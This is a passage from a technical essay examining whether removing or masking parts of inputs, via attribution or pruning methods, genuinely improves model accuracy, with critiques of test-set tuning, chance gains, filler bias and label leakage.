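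The timing of the removal also matters. If the learner has already built its table with 64 entries, setting the three useless coins to zero at test time doesn't help. The learner then uses only eight of the entries, which are as likely to be empty as the others, so its expected accuracy stays at 62%. To improve, it has to be retrained on fewer features. Masking can help a model that adds up weighted features, even when the model is frozen, because a zero cancels a useless feature's contribution.

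### An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

Large language models have trained on far more text than any such table could hold, but irrelevant content can still mislead them. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The added sentence said that a neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. OpenAI's Codex model correctly answered $48 without that sentence, but with it answered $96, $192 or $960, depending on the style of reasoning the prompt called for.

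When Codex reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added. It solved only 6% of the problems correctly with every sentence tested. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones (to 80.7%).

The size of the drop may partly reflect how Shi and colleagues chose their problems. They used ones that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, and on a broader set the same method scored only about 60%. Some of the original solutions may have been lucky, in which case any change to the wording could have spoiled them. A control with harmless rewording would show how much of the drop is due to luck, though luck is unlikely to explain the large difference between related and unrelated sentences.

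Removing the irrelevant sentence restores the original problem, but other remedies recovered some of the lost accuracy without removing anything. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant content affects both which reasoning steps a model chooses and its arithmetic. They also found that training on problems with strong distractors makes models more robust.

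### Distractors in newer models

Distraction remains a problem in much more capable models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven sets of tasks, including mathematics, the use of software tools and questions about documents. Some distractors were random documents or chat histories. Others, called hard negatives, were texts that a language model wrote to look relevant without helping to solve the problem.

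The effect of hard negatives varied widely between tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as search and a calculator, which improved results on clean tasks but worsened them when distractors were present. They attribute the decline partly to models relying too much on tool outputs and surrounding text.

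How much harm a distractor does depends on what else is in the prompt. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed a passage containing the answer among many others, in prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other passages included harmless text, which was filler or random, and hard distractors, which were about the subject of the question but didn't contain the answer. The first few hard distractors caused most of the loss in accuracy. For one model on one dataset, replacing the first 10% of the harmless text with hard distractors lowered accuracy 58% as much as replacing all of it.

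Gao and colleagues explain this by the way language models distribute attention. A model gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. Suppose a token in a hard distractor receives $r$ times the weight of a token in harmless text, and hard distractors make up a share $p$ of a long prompt. The weight on the passage with the answer is then approximately proportional to

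$$\frac{1}{1 + p(r - 1)}.$$

In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information from the prompt, $r$ was about 340 when the harmless text was filler. With 20% hard distractors, the right passage would receive about 1.5% of the weight it would get with no hard distractors. Reducing hard distractors to 10% would raise this only to 2.9%. On this account, a pruning method has to remove nearly all the hard distractors before it helps much.

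But pruning also shortens the prompt, and Gao and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from that of removing hard distractors. In one series, 80% of the distractors were hard, and they removed only hard ones. In the other, 80% were random passages, and they removed only those. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the prompt shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. The first series gained more only below that length, where it had almost no hard distractors left.

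The attention formula alone doesn't explain this result. It implies that removing random passages should help little while the hard distractors remain, unless random passages compete for attention much more strongly than filler does. Prompt length probably has its own effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which longer prompts lowered performance even when the added text was whitespace or the model could not attend to it. A study that credits its gain to removing the right passages should therefore include a control that removes the same amount of text at random.

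Some errors that look like distraction come from ambiguous input. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to find a numeric code in a long text. Adding codes with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower accuracy. Adding one sentence identical to the right one except for the number lowered accuracy from 100% to 67%, and adding two lowered it to 33%, with 15 trials each. If the sentences differ only in the number, no reader could tell which is right, and guessing would give 50% with one false sentence and 33% with two. Masking only the false sentences would therefore require already having the answer.

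Text that looks irrelevant can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, and its leading answers included "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that the main language in Russia is Russian came first, the leading answers shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence made clear what kind of answer was wanted, even though it didn't contain the answer. A pruning method that classified it as irrelevant would have removed a useful hint.

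### Pruning with a separate model

In these experiments, the researchers knew which text was irrelevant because they had added it themselves. A practical system has to identify irrelevant text from the question and the prompt alone. Many such systems exist for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine supplies documents and a language model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) surveys methods that extract useful sentences, delete tokens or summarize the documents. Most of the pruning methods with published comparisons use a separate model to judge relevance.

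Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, reported one of the largest gains. Their method uses a small language model to score each document by how probable it makes the question, and keeps the documents with the best scores. It then scores each remaining token $x_i$ by

$$s_i = \text{perplexity}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \text{perplexity}(x_i \mid \text{question}, x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before the token and perplexity measures how unexpected the token is. A token scores high if knowing the question makes it easier to predict.

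The method was tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo on questions that each came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives accuracy by that document's position.

| Prompt | Share of tokens kept | First | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| LongLLMLingua, light pruning | 49% | 77.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| LongLLMLingua, heavy pruning | 25% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 74.7% |

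GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% without any documents, which was higher than its score with the full prompt when the answer was in the tenth document. Pruning recovered most of this loss but made little difference when the answer came first. The gain therefore comes largely from correcting the model's weakness with information in the middle of a long prompt. The paper's headline gain of 21.4 points includes the effect of moving the most relevant documents to the front. Without reordering, the gain was 17.1 points.

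The choice of tokens clearly matters here. An older method by the same group, which ignores the question, scored 23.5% when the answer was in the tenth document and the method kept about a quarter of the tokens.

In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains. Their pruner is a small network that reads the question and a passage together and decides which sentences to keep. They trained it on labels from Llama-3-8B, which answered questions from passages and cited the sentences it used. They chose Llama-2-7B as the answering model because it relies more on the supplied text than stronger models do. The results below are for the version of the pruner that also ranks passages, at its stricter setting.

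| Questions | Full text | Pruned text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8% | 72.6% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | 57.0% | 56.0% | 18% |
| TyDi QA | 73.9% | 73.6% | 24% |
| PopQA | 57.8% | 59.5% | 24% |
| Course syllabuses | 52.9% | 51.0% | 24% |
| Biomedical questions | 80.7% | 80.3% | 33% |
| News | 93.5% | 96.3% | 31% |

Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell on four. The gain on PopQA is the most convincing because that test has about 14,000 questions, while the news test has only 200. Even if the gain is real, it may not come only from giving Llama-2-7B less text, because the pruner learned from a newer model and may do part of the answering by picking out the sentence that contains the answer.

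Chirkova and colleagues also tested LongLLMLingua, which didn't beat the full text on any of the seven datasets at any setting. One likely reason is that their system supplied only five passages, usually selected by a strong ranking model, so there was less irrelevant text to remove than in a prompt with 20 documents.

Pruning can also remove information needed to answer the question. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) tested pruning on questions about long conversations, with Qwen3-8B as the answering model. Pruning lowered the overall average compared with ordinary retrieval, apparently because it often removed details that contained the answer.

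These results are weak evidence about explanations, because the scores come from a model other than the one that answers. The scores in *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) look like attributions, since the method treats passages as players in a cooperative game, as SHAP does with features. But a separate network with only 3 million parameters computes them from sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. *XProvence* (2026), a multilingual successor to Provence, also takes its scores from a separate ranking model. If such a system raises accuracy, it has found relevant text, but it hasn't shown which text the answering model used.

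### FrugalPrompt and its controls

*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tokens with the highest attribution scores and gives the shortened prompt to a frozen language model. The scores are computed for BERT, a much smaller network with 110 million parameters, not for the model that answers. The paper compares two attribution methods, GlobEnc and DecompX, on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. The table shows results with GlobEnc for commonsense questions and school mathematics.

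| Model | Common sense: full | 80% kept | 50% kept | Mathematics: full | 80% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 81.3% | 79.8% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.4% | 86.2% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 66.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.9% | 75.3% | 70.5% | 77.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 95.6% | 70.4% | 27.7% |
| o3-mini | 84.5% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 96.1% | 72.4% | 33.2% |

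On a third task, judging whether movie reviews were positive, the five models scored about 95% with full reviews and between 92% and 94% with half of the tokens. Neither attribution method beat the full prompt on any of these three tasks. On the fourth task, summarizing news, scores also generally fell as the prompt got shorter. The aim of shortening prompts was to save money, and keeping 80% of the tokens often lowered accuracy only slightly outside mathematics.

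Raiyan and colleagues derive a limit on the harm. If $D$ is the set of deleted tokens, $q$ is their number and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

$$\text{added loss} \le C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1),$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants for the task. The first term covers the harm from losing each token separately, and the second covers the additional harm from losing tokens together. Deleting 20 tokens creates 190 pairs and deleting 50 creates 1,225, which fits the steep losses in mathematics, where the meaning of a number depends on the words around it. But the result assumes that BERT's scores limit the harm to a different model, which Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge they did not check. It also only limits losses and gives no reason to expect a gain.

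Their controls, which keep random tokens or the lowest-scoring ones, are more informative. The next table shows accuracy with half of the tokens.

| Task and model | Scores from | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, o3-mini | GlobEnc | 93.2% | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| Movie reviews, o3-mini | DecompX | 64.1% | 89.3% | 69.6% |
| Common sense, Gemini 2.0 | GlobEnc | 82.7% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
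| Common sense, Gemini 2.0 | DecompX | 77.4% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Mathematics, o3-mini | GlobEnc | 33.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics, o3-mini | DecompX | 53.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

In five of the six rows, the top-scoring half of the tokens did better than a random half, so the scores identify useful tokens. The exception was DecompX on movie reviews, where the top half did worse than the bottom half, and both did far worse than a random half.

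This pattern could arise because DecompX's scores are signed, meaning they show whether a token counts for or against a particular class. If that class were "positive" for every review, the top half would keep mostly praise and the bottom half mostly criticism. Negative reviews would then look positive when cut to the top half, and positive reviews would look negative when cut to the bottom half. A random half would keep the balance of praise and criticism. Raiyan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

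They suggest instead that high accuracy with random or low-scoring tokens may mean that the models saw the test questions during training. They also list other possibilities, including general knowledge and clues in the answer options. A long review usually states its verdict several times, which may be enough to explain why half its words suffice.

### Pruning by the model's own attributions

A few studies prune the input using attributions from the same model that answers the question. Like LIME, *ContextCite* (2024) scores each part of the supplied text by how removing it changes the probability of the model's original response. Keeping only the high-scoring parts and asking the model again improved question answering on several benchmarks.

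These masks depend on the model's own response, so they can't leak the correct answer. In the video experiment by Pollard and Wray, by contrast, the scores measured each frame's effect on the correct option. The gain is somewhat surprising, because a mask made for a wrong answer should preserve whatever misled the model, as in the two-cue example. One possible explanation is that a wrong answer may draw on both a misleading passage and the right one. The mask would then keep both and remove the rest of the text, and part of the gain would come from the shorter prompt.

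ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which uses less computation by estimating the scores from the model's attention weights. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require two passages, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with ContextCite at 32 runs. Giving the model only the two relevant passages worked substantially better than giving it everything, but someone has to have marked those passages in advance.

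This is the best evidence here that explanations of a language model can improve its answers by removing text. But the comparison with a single ordinary answer favors ContextCite, because its additional runs of the model could be used to improve answers in other ways. Shi and colleagues, for example, gained almost 16 points on arithmetic by taking a majority vote over 20 answers, without removing any text.

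A separate model's attribution scores can be evidence about the answering model, but only if someone has checked that the two models' scores agree. *AttriBoT* (2024) shows that a small model can approximate a larger model's attributions reasonably well. Its method scores each part of the text by the effect of leaving it out, using the small model to discard the low-scoring parts and then the large model to score the rest.

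### Whether better models gain less

The gain from pruning was 17 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 and at most three points with Provence in 2025. Provence used a weaker answering model and prompts with fewer documents, so the smaller gains don't show that the benefit of pruning is disappearing.

Lee and colleagues gave seven models the same tasks, so their results allow a more direct comparison. They average scores with the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low values. With hard negatives, the smallest DeepSeek model's harmonic mean falls by 80.6%, largely because one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while its ordinary average falls by 45%. The table uses ordinary averages over the eleven datasets.

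| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 26.8 |

A random document lowered the scores of the two Gemini models by about 6 points and those of the two smallest models by 12 to 14. Better models therefore seem to gain less from the removal of plainly irrelevant text, although DeepSeek-R1 lost more than its clean score would suggest. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 23 points, slightly more than the smallest model's, so the pattern does not hold for them. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by both kinds of distractor.

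A model's ability to ignore distracting text may depend largely on whether developers train for it. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for identifying the helpful parts of a noisy prompt as well as for correct answers. Its average score with hard negatives, calculated as a harmonic mean, rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers. A mask has less to correct when a model has learned to disregard misleading text.

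## Gains from tuning, chance and unfamiliar inputs

Masking can also appear to help when it removes nothing harmful. The researchers may have used the test cases to choose their settings, or the test set may be too small to measure the gain. Whatever replaces the masked input may also push the model towards answers that happen to be right.

### Choosing settings on the test set

A masking method needs several settings, such as the share of the input to keep, the score threshold and the patch size. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of these, none of which affects accuracy, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, about what one would expect from 600 test cases and an accuracy of 93%. The best of the 20 results will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.9 points on average. If the researcher reports only that result, useless masks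 will seem to raise accuracy by that amount.

In practice, all the settings share the same test cases, so their errors are correlated. If a test set happens to contain many easy cases, every setting looks good on it, and so does the whole input. This shared error cancels out in the comparison. If the errors of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain in points from picking the best of 20 is

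$$1.87\,\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs to measure how similar their errors were. On average, two models were both right or both wrong in 85% of cases, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For equally accurate models, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the gain from 1.9 points to 1.2. Masks that differ only in their threshold, applied to one frozen model, probably produce more similar errors than 66 different networks do. With a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be 0.6 points.

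Dentamaro and colleagues describe training and test sets for MUPAX but no validation set, a third set of cases reserved for choosing settings. They use different patch sizes and numbers of masks for different tasks and don't explain how they chose them. On cats and dogs, their main results use the best of the four MUPAX settings they report. They didn't do the same for LIME, using its F1 of 0.90 with five regions of the picture in the main comparison even though keeping 15 regions raised it to 0.92. Chance can't explain the large differences between MUPAX's settings, but it could account for part of a two-point gain over using the whole image.

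### Selecting features outside cross-validation

Selection bias can be much larger when there are thousands of options and few cases. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) examined claims that the activity of two or three genes was enough to classify tumors almost perfectly. One dataset covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, and another covered 7,129 genes in 72 leukemia samples.

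With so few samples, researchers usually estimate the error by cross-validation. In the tenfold version, they divide the samples into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The earlier studies had selected their genes using all the samples before estimating the error, so each test sample had already helped decide which genes the classifier would use. Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection in every round, using only that round's training samples.

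| Data | Error, genes selected on all samples | Error, genes selected in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, labels shuffled | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the labels were shuffled at random 20 times, so the genes contained no information about them. The biased procedure still found 128 genes that appeared to classify the samples almost without error, and even eight genes gave an apparent error of only about 10%.

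Their corrected estimates also show that discarding genes didn't noticeably improve the predictions of one type of classifier. Most of the genes were unnecessary, since the error stayed about the same until roughly 64 were left, and then rose sharply.

A later paper on gene selection, *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, distinguishes this bias from a milder one, in which researchers find candidate sets of genes on the training samples and use the validation samples only to pick the best set. Choosing a mask threshold on the test set is closer to the milder bias, because the same threshold applies to every case. MUPAX uses each test case's correct label to choose that case's mask, which is closer to the more severe bias.

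### Counting the cases that changed

Even without any tuning, a small test set can produce a gain by chance. The calculation is simplest when the highest possible accuracy $p^*$ is known, as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who set it themselves by randomizing labels. The probability that a classifier limited to $p^*$ gets at least $k$ of $N$ test cases right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

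In the two-cue example, the chance of scoring 84% or more falls from one in five with 100 cases to less than one in a thousand with 1,000.

With real data, the accuracy on whole inputs is also an estimate, and it comes from the same cases as the masked accuracy. The right comparison is therefore a paired one. McNemar's test ignores all cases in which masking changes nothing and counts two kinds of change: the errors that masking corrects, $b$, and the right answers that it spoils, $c$. If masking has no real effect on accuracy, each changed case is equally likely to be of either kind, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. When $b + c$ is large, one can instead compute

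$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance.

A real gain can fail this test. With 100 cases, removing the weaker cue from the input of the model that sometimes follows it would typically correct about ten errors and introduce about four new ones. A split at least that uneven occurs by chance 18% of the time.

The published splits for MUPAX imply 600 test images of cats and dogs (20% of 3,000) and 333 test lung scans (30% of 1,110). If we treat F1 as accuracy, which is roughly right here, MUPAX gains about 12 correct images and 20 correct scans. Dentamaro and colleagues don't report how many errors the masks corrected and how many correct answers they made wrong. The table shows how much these counts matter.

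| Test set | Corrected | Spoiled | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 images | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 600 images | 22 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 600 images | 30 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 333 scans | 20 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| 333 scans | 40 | 20 | 0.013 |
| 333 scans | 60 | 40 | 0.057 |

The gain on cats and dogs could be convincing or unremarkable. The gain on lung scans would be hard to attribute to chance, because for the last row to hold, the masks would have to correct all of the network's 60 or so errors and make 40 right answers wrong.

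However, the test set probably didn't contain 333 scans. With masks from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, the network's average scores were 0.25 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.33 for F1. A network gets these scores if it gives every scan the same class and the two classes are equally common. But according to *MosMedData* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, only 254 of the 1,110 scans are normal. If the test set were a random 30% of these scans, giving every scan the same class would produce an average F1 of about 0.44 or 0.19, depending on the class.

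The test set was therefore probably a smaller, balanced one. A PaddlePaddle tutorial on the same collection, *MosMedData*, works with 100 normal and 100 infected scans, and 30% of those would be 60. MUPAX's scores fit this number. A network would get its precision of 0.91, recall of 0.88 and F1 of 0.88 by correctly classifying all 30 scans of one class and 23 of the 30 in the other. Other sizes would fit too, and we don't know whether Dentamaro and colleagues used this subset. If they did, the gain is from 49 correct scans to 53. Even if the masks corrected four errors and introduced none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

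For cats and dogs, the F1 score with SHAP masks is 0.45 when the two classes are averaged equally, but 0.62 when they are weighted by size. These figures should be nearly the same on a balanced test set, and a gap this large is possible only if more than two thirds of the pictures belong to one class. The row may contain a misprint, or Dentamaro and colleagues may have tested SHAP on different pictures, in which case a paired comparison with the other methods would be impossible.

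Chance doesn't explain the landmark results. For the point near the ear canal, the average error fell by 13.8 pixels across about 200 X-rays, more than ten times the standard error of the difference. The masks there depend on the radiologist's marks, which is enough to explain such a large drop.

### How filler changes a model's answers

Researchers often replace the discarded parts of an input with black or zeros, which a frozen model processes like any other input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, the predictions of a standard network, ResNet-50, shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with many black squares slightly resembles.

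Removing the least important regions first also changed the network's answers quickly, so the loss of relevant content can't be the main cause. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new answers had little connection in meaning to the original ones.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a similar effect in medicine. When they masked parts of brain scans, a network's answers shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumor was still visible. Following earlier work, they measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each class with and without masking:

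$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{class shares, masked}\,\big\|\,\text{class shares, whole}\big).$$

If a model labels half of the whole scans "tumor" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. The bias measures how far the predictions shift, but accuracy can rise or fall when they do.

In the two-cue example, discarding cue $B$ can raise or lower the model's accuracy, depending on how it is done. Removing $B$ restored accuracy to 80%, on the assumption that $B$ could disappear completely. Suppose we instead set $B$ to 0. The cues then disagree whenever $A$ shows 1, and the model follows the substituted 0 in 30% of those cases. It answers 0 in 65% of all cases, and its accuracy falls to 71%, below the 74% it scores with both cues.

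This masked model is right in 86% of the cases with label 0 and 56% of those with label 1. If 80% of the test cases have label 0, its accuracy is 80%, while the unmasked model's is still 74%. This six-point gain is as large as the one from removing $B$, but it depends entirely on the filler. Setting $B$ to 1 on the same test set would lower accuracy to 62%.

By the same reasoning, masking brain scans could raise accuracy if most patients in the test set are healthy, or if the network raises too many false alarms. Sridhar and colleagues didn't test this. The second kind of gain can occur even on a balanced test set, because the filler can offset the network's existing tendency to raise false alarms.

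MUPAX's results on lung scans may include such an effect. If the test set was balanced, the published scores imply that the network's errors on whole scans were spread fairly evenly over the two classes, while almost all its errors on masked scans were on scans from one class. Zeroed blocks could have made the network more likely to predict the other class. But using the correct answer to choose the masks could also have produced this pattern, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

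### Why the comparison with other methods may be unfair

Missingness bias can also make a good explanation look bad. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME rated highest for ResNet-50 and recorded how often the network changed its answer. They repeated this with explanations made for other networks and with random ones. The answers changed at about the same rate in every case, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one. After they retrained the network on pictures with half of the squares blacked out at random, removing the regions its own explanation rated highest clearly changed its answers most often.

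The explanations also depend on the filler, because LIME computes its scores from altered pictures. Across eight filler colors, the top-rated regions for ResNet-50 agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

This adds to MUPAX's advantage over the other methods, because MUPAX accepts only masks with which the network does well despite the zeroed blocks. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients don't check how the network reacts to zeros, so their masks may keep the right regions and still cause it to make mistakes. In an extreme case, the Integrated Gradients masks made the network give every lung scan the same class. In the ablations on cats and dogs, three versions of SHAP and one of Grad-CAM also scored 0.33, the F1 for giving every picture the same class. Such results are weak evidence of whether a method found the relevant parts of the input.

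MUPAX's lead over its competitors, such as 0.88 against 0.42 on lung scans, is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are better. Filling the removed parts of the input less conspicuously, for example with the noisy linear imputation of Rong and colleagues, would make the comparison fairer.

### Models that tolerate missing parts

Another remedy is to use a model that isn't disturbed by missing parts, such as a vision transformer that skips the removed patches. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer still predicted all the ImageNet classes about equally often with half of each picture removed. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

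In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) adapt an existing network with Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET). They divide an input into a signal, which supports the same label probabilities as the whole input, and a distractor, which has no bearing on the label. DiET aims to make the network's output stay the same when the distractor is erased. Because the two parts aren't known in advance, DiET alternates between finding masks that separate them and adjusting the network.

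It starts with masks that keep everything and an exact copy $f$ of the original network $f_0$. In the first step, it shrinks each mask $m$ while trying to keep the copy's output the same, by minimizing

$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1\,\|f(x) - f(x_m)\|_1,$$

where $x_m$ is the masked input. The first term is the size of the mask and the second is the change in output. DiET then rounds the mask to ones and zeros. In the next step, it keeps the masks fixed and trains the copy to minimize

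$$\|f(x) - f(x_m)\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\|f_0(x) - f(x)\|_1.$$

The copy learns to give the same output with and without the mask, while staying close to the original network on whole inputs. DiET repeats both steps with progressively smaller masks and fills the removed areas with a uniform color close to the dataset's average.

On three image datasets, the adapted networks gave the same answer as the originals for at least 99.5% of whole pictures and 97.5% of masked ones. In one test, Bhalla and colleagues planted a faint noise patch in the chest X-rays of one class, so they knew what the network relied on. They measured the overlap between each explanation and the patch, where 1 is a perfect match. DiET scored 0.82, the best competing method 0.53 and Grad-CAM 0.

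DiET is supposed to keep the noise patch, even though the patch is a shortcut, because anything that predicts the label in the data counts as signal by definition, including grass behind a cow. DiET also aims to reproduce the original network's answers, including its mistakes, so it isn't designed to raise accuracy. It would help here by removing much of the distortion from the filler.

A network trained on masks that it helped to find could learn to predict the answer from their shape, as jointly trained selectors and predictors do. The masks matched the planted patch well on the X-rays, which suggests that this didn't happen there. But DiET scored only 0.46 on a harder set of handwritten digits, so the masks there included much irrelevant content or missed parts of the digit.

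Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the network frozen and adjusts only its final scores. If $z$ is the list of scores for the classes, MCal replaces it with

$$Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. For the brain scans, which have four classes, that is 20 numbers in total. Sridhar and colleagues fit these numbers so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the network's own answer for the whole input. They recommend a separate correction for each share of the input removed, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

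On a table of breast cancer measurements, MCal reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002, while retraining reduced it to 0.006. The model was a set of decision trees with a built-in way of handling missing values, but using that method raised the bias to 0.21. On the brain scans, retraining worked best.

MCal can correct a general bias towards one class, but it can't recover evidence hidden by masking. Because it never uses the correct answers, it should also remove accuracy gains that come only from such a bias. But Sridhar and colleagues fitted it on randomly masked inputs, so masks from an attribution method, which have a different pattern, could still bias the predictions.

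## A sequence of tests that separates the causes

Several causes can produce the same rise in accuracy, but the effect of changing the masks, the predictor or the test data depends on the cause. A skeptical reader should first check whether the masks depend on the correct answer, because such masks can pass several of the later tests.

### Recompute every mask without the label

This test uses the same method, settings and model, but computes each mask for the class the model predicts from the whole input instead of the true label. If the gain disappears, it depended on the label. In the two-cue example, accuracy is 92% with masks made for the true label. Given the whole input, an ideal predictor always answers with $A$'s value, so a mask made for its prediction keeps $A$. Accuracy then falls to 80%, the same as on the whole input.

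Many published evaluations skip this step. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that earlier studies often explained the true class or used only images that the model had classified correctly. Using only correctly classified images avoids leakage, but masking can't raise accuracy on images the model already gets right. The paper explains predicted classes instead, partly because the true class is often unknown in practice. In one example, a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the explanation of "hammerhead" suggests that the shape of the shark's tail caused the error.

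If the gain disappears with predicted-label masks, the input may still have contained something harmful, because these masks tend to preserve the model's mistakes. The model that sometimes follows $B$ scores 74% on the whole input, 92% with true-label masks and 74% with predicted-label masks. Removing $B$ from every input gives 80%, so six of the 18 points gained with true-label masks were available without label leakage. It is therefore also worth trying masks that aren't made for any class, such as those from the SHAP-KL method of Jethani and colleagues, or a single mask for all inputs, chosen on other data.

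### Aim the mask at a wrong class

Next, the experimenter makes each mask for a class known to be wrong and records the accuracy and how often the model answers with that class.

In the two-cue example, the mask now keeps whichever cue agrees with the wrong label. The predictor is right only when both cues are right, so its accuracy falls to 48%. It gives the wrong label in the other 52%, compared with 20% on the whole input. The cues disagree in 44% of cases, and in all of these the predictor gives whichever class the mask was made for.

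With two classes, there is a limit on how well the two kinds of mask can do together. Suppose every case gets a mask for class 1, whatever its label. No label is needed for this, so accuracy can't exceed the ideal accuracy on the whole input, $A^*$. These are true-label masks for the cases in class 1 and wrong-class masks for the rest. Doing the same for class 0 and adding the two results gives

$$A_{\text{true}} + A_{\text{wrong}} \le 2A^*.$$

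If true-label masks score 12 points above the ideal, wrong-class masks must score at least 12 points below it. Here they score 32 points below.

A drop in accuracy isn't enough to show leakage, though. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a network that produces a separate mask for each of 20 classes from the image alone. They then applied masks for one class to images of another. The table shows the average probability that a frozen classifier gave to "cat" on images containing cats.

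| Masks from | No mask | Cat mask | Dog mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 72.8% | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.8% | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 72.8% | 49.6% | 41.9% |

A precise dog mask should hide a cat, so the low figure in the first row is a good result for the method. It is close to the 5% that a classifier would give each of 20 classes if it had no information about the picture. A sharp rise in the probability of "dog" would mean that the mask was steering the classifier, but Stalder and colleagues don't report that probability. Pictures with both animals are unsuitable for the test because "dog" would be a correct answer.

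On images containing people, their masks for "person" also raised the probability of that class slightly, from 69.4% to 71.0%. People often appear with other objects in this dataset. Hiding a car removes evidence for a competing class, so the probability of "person" can rise even if the classifier recognizes the person no better.

### Classify from the masks alone

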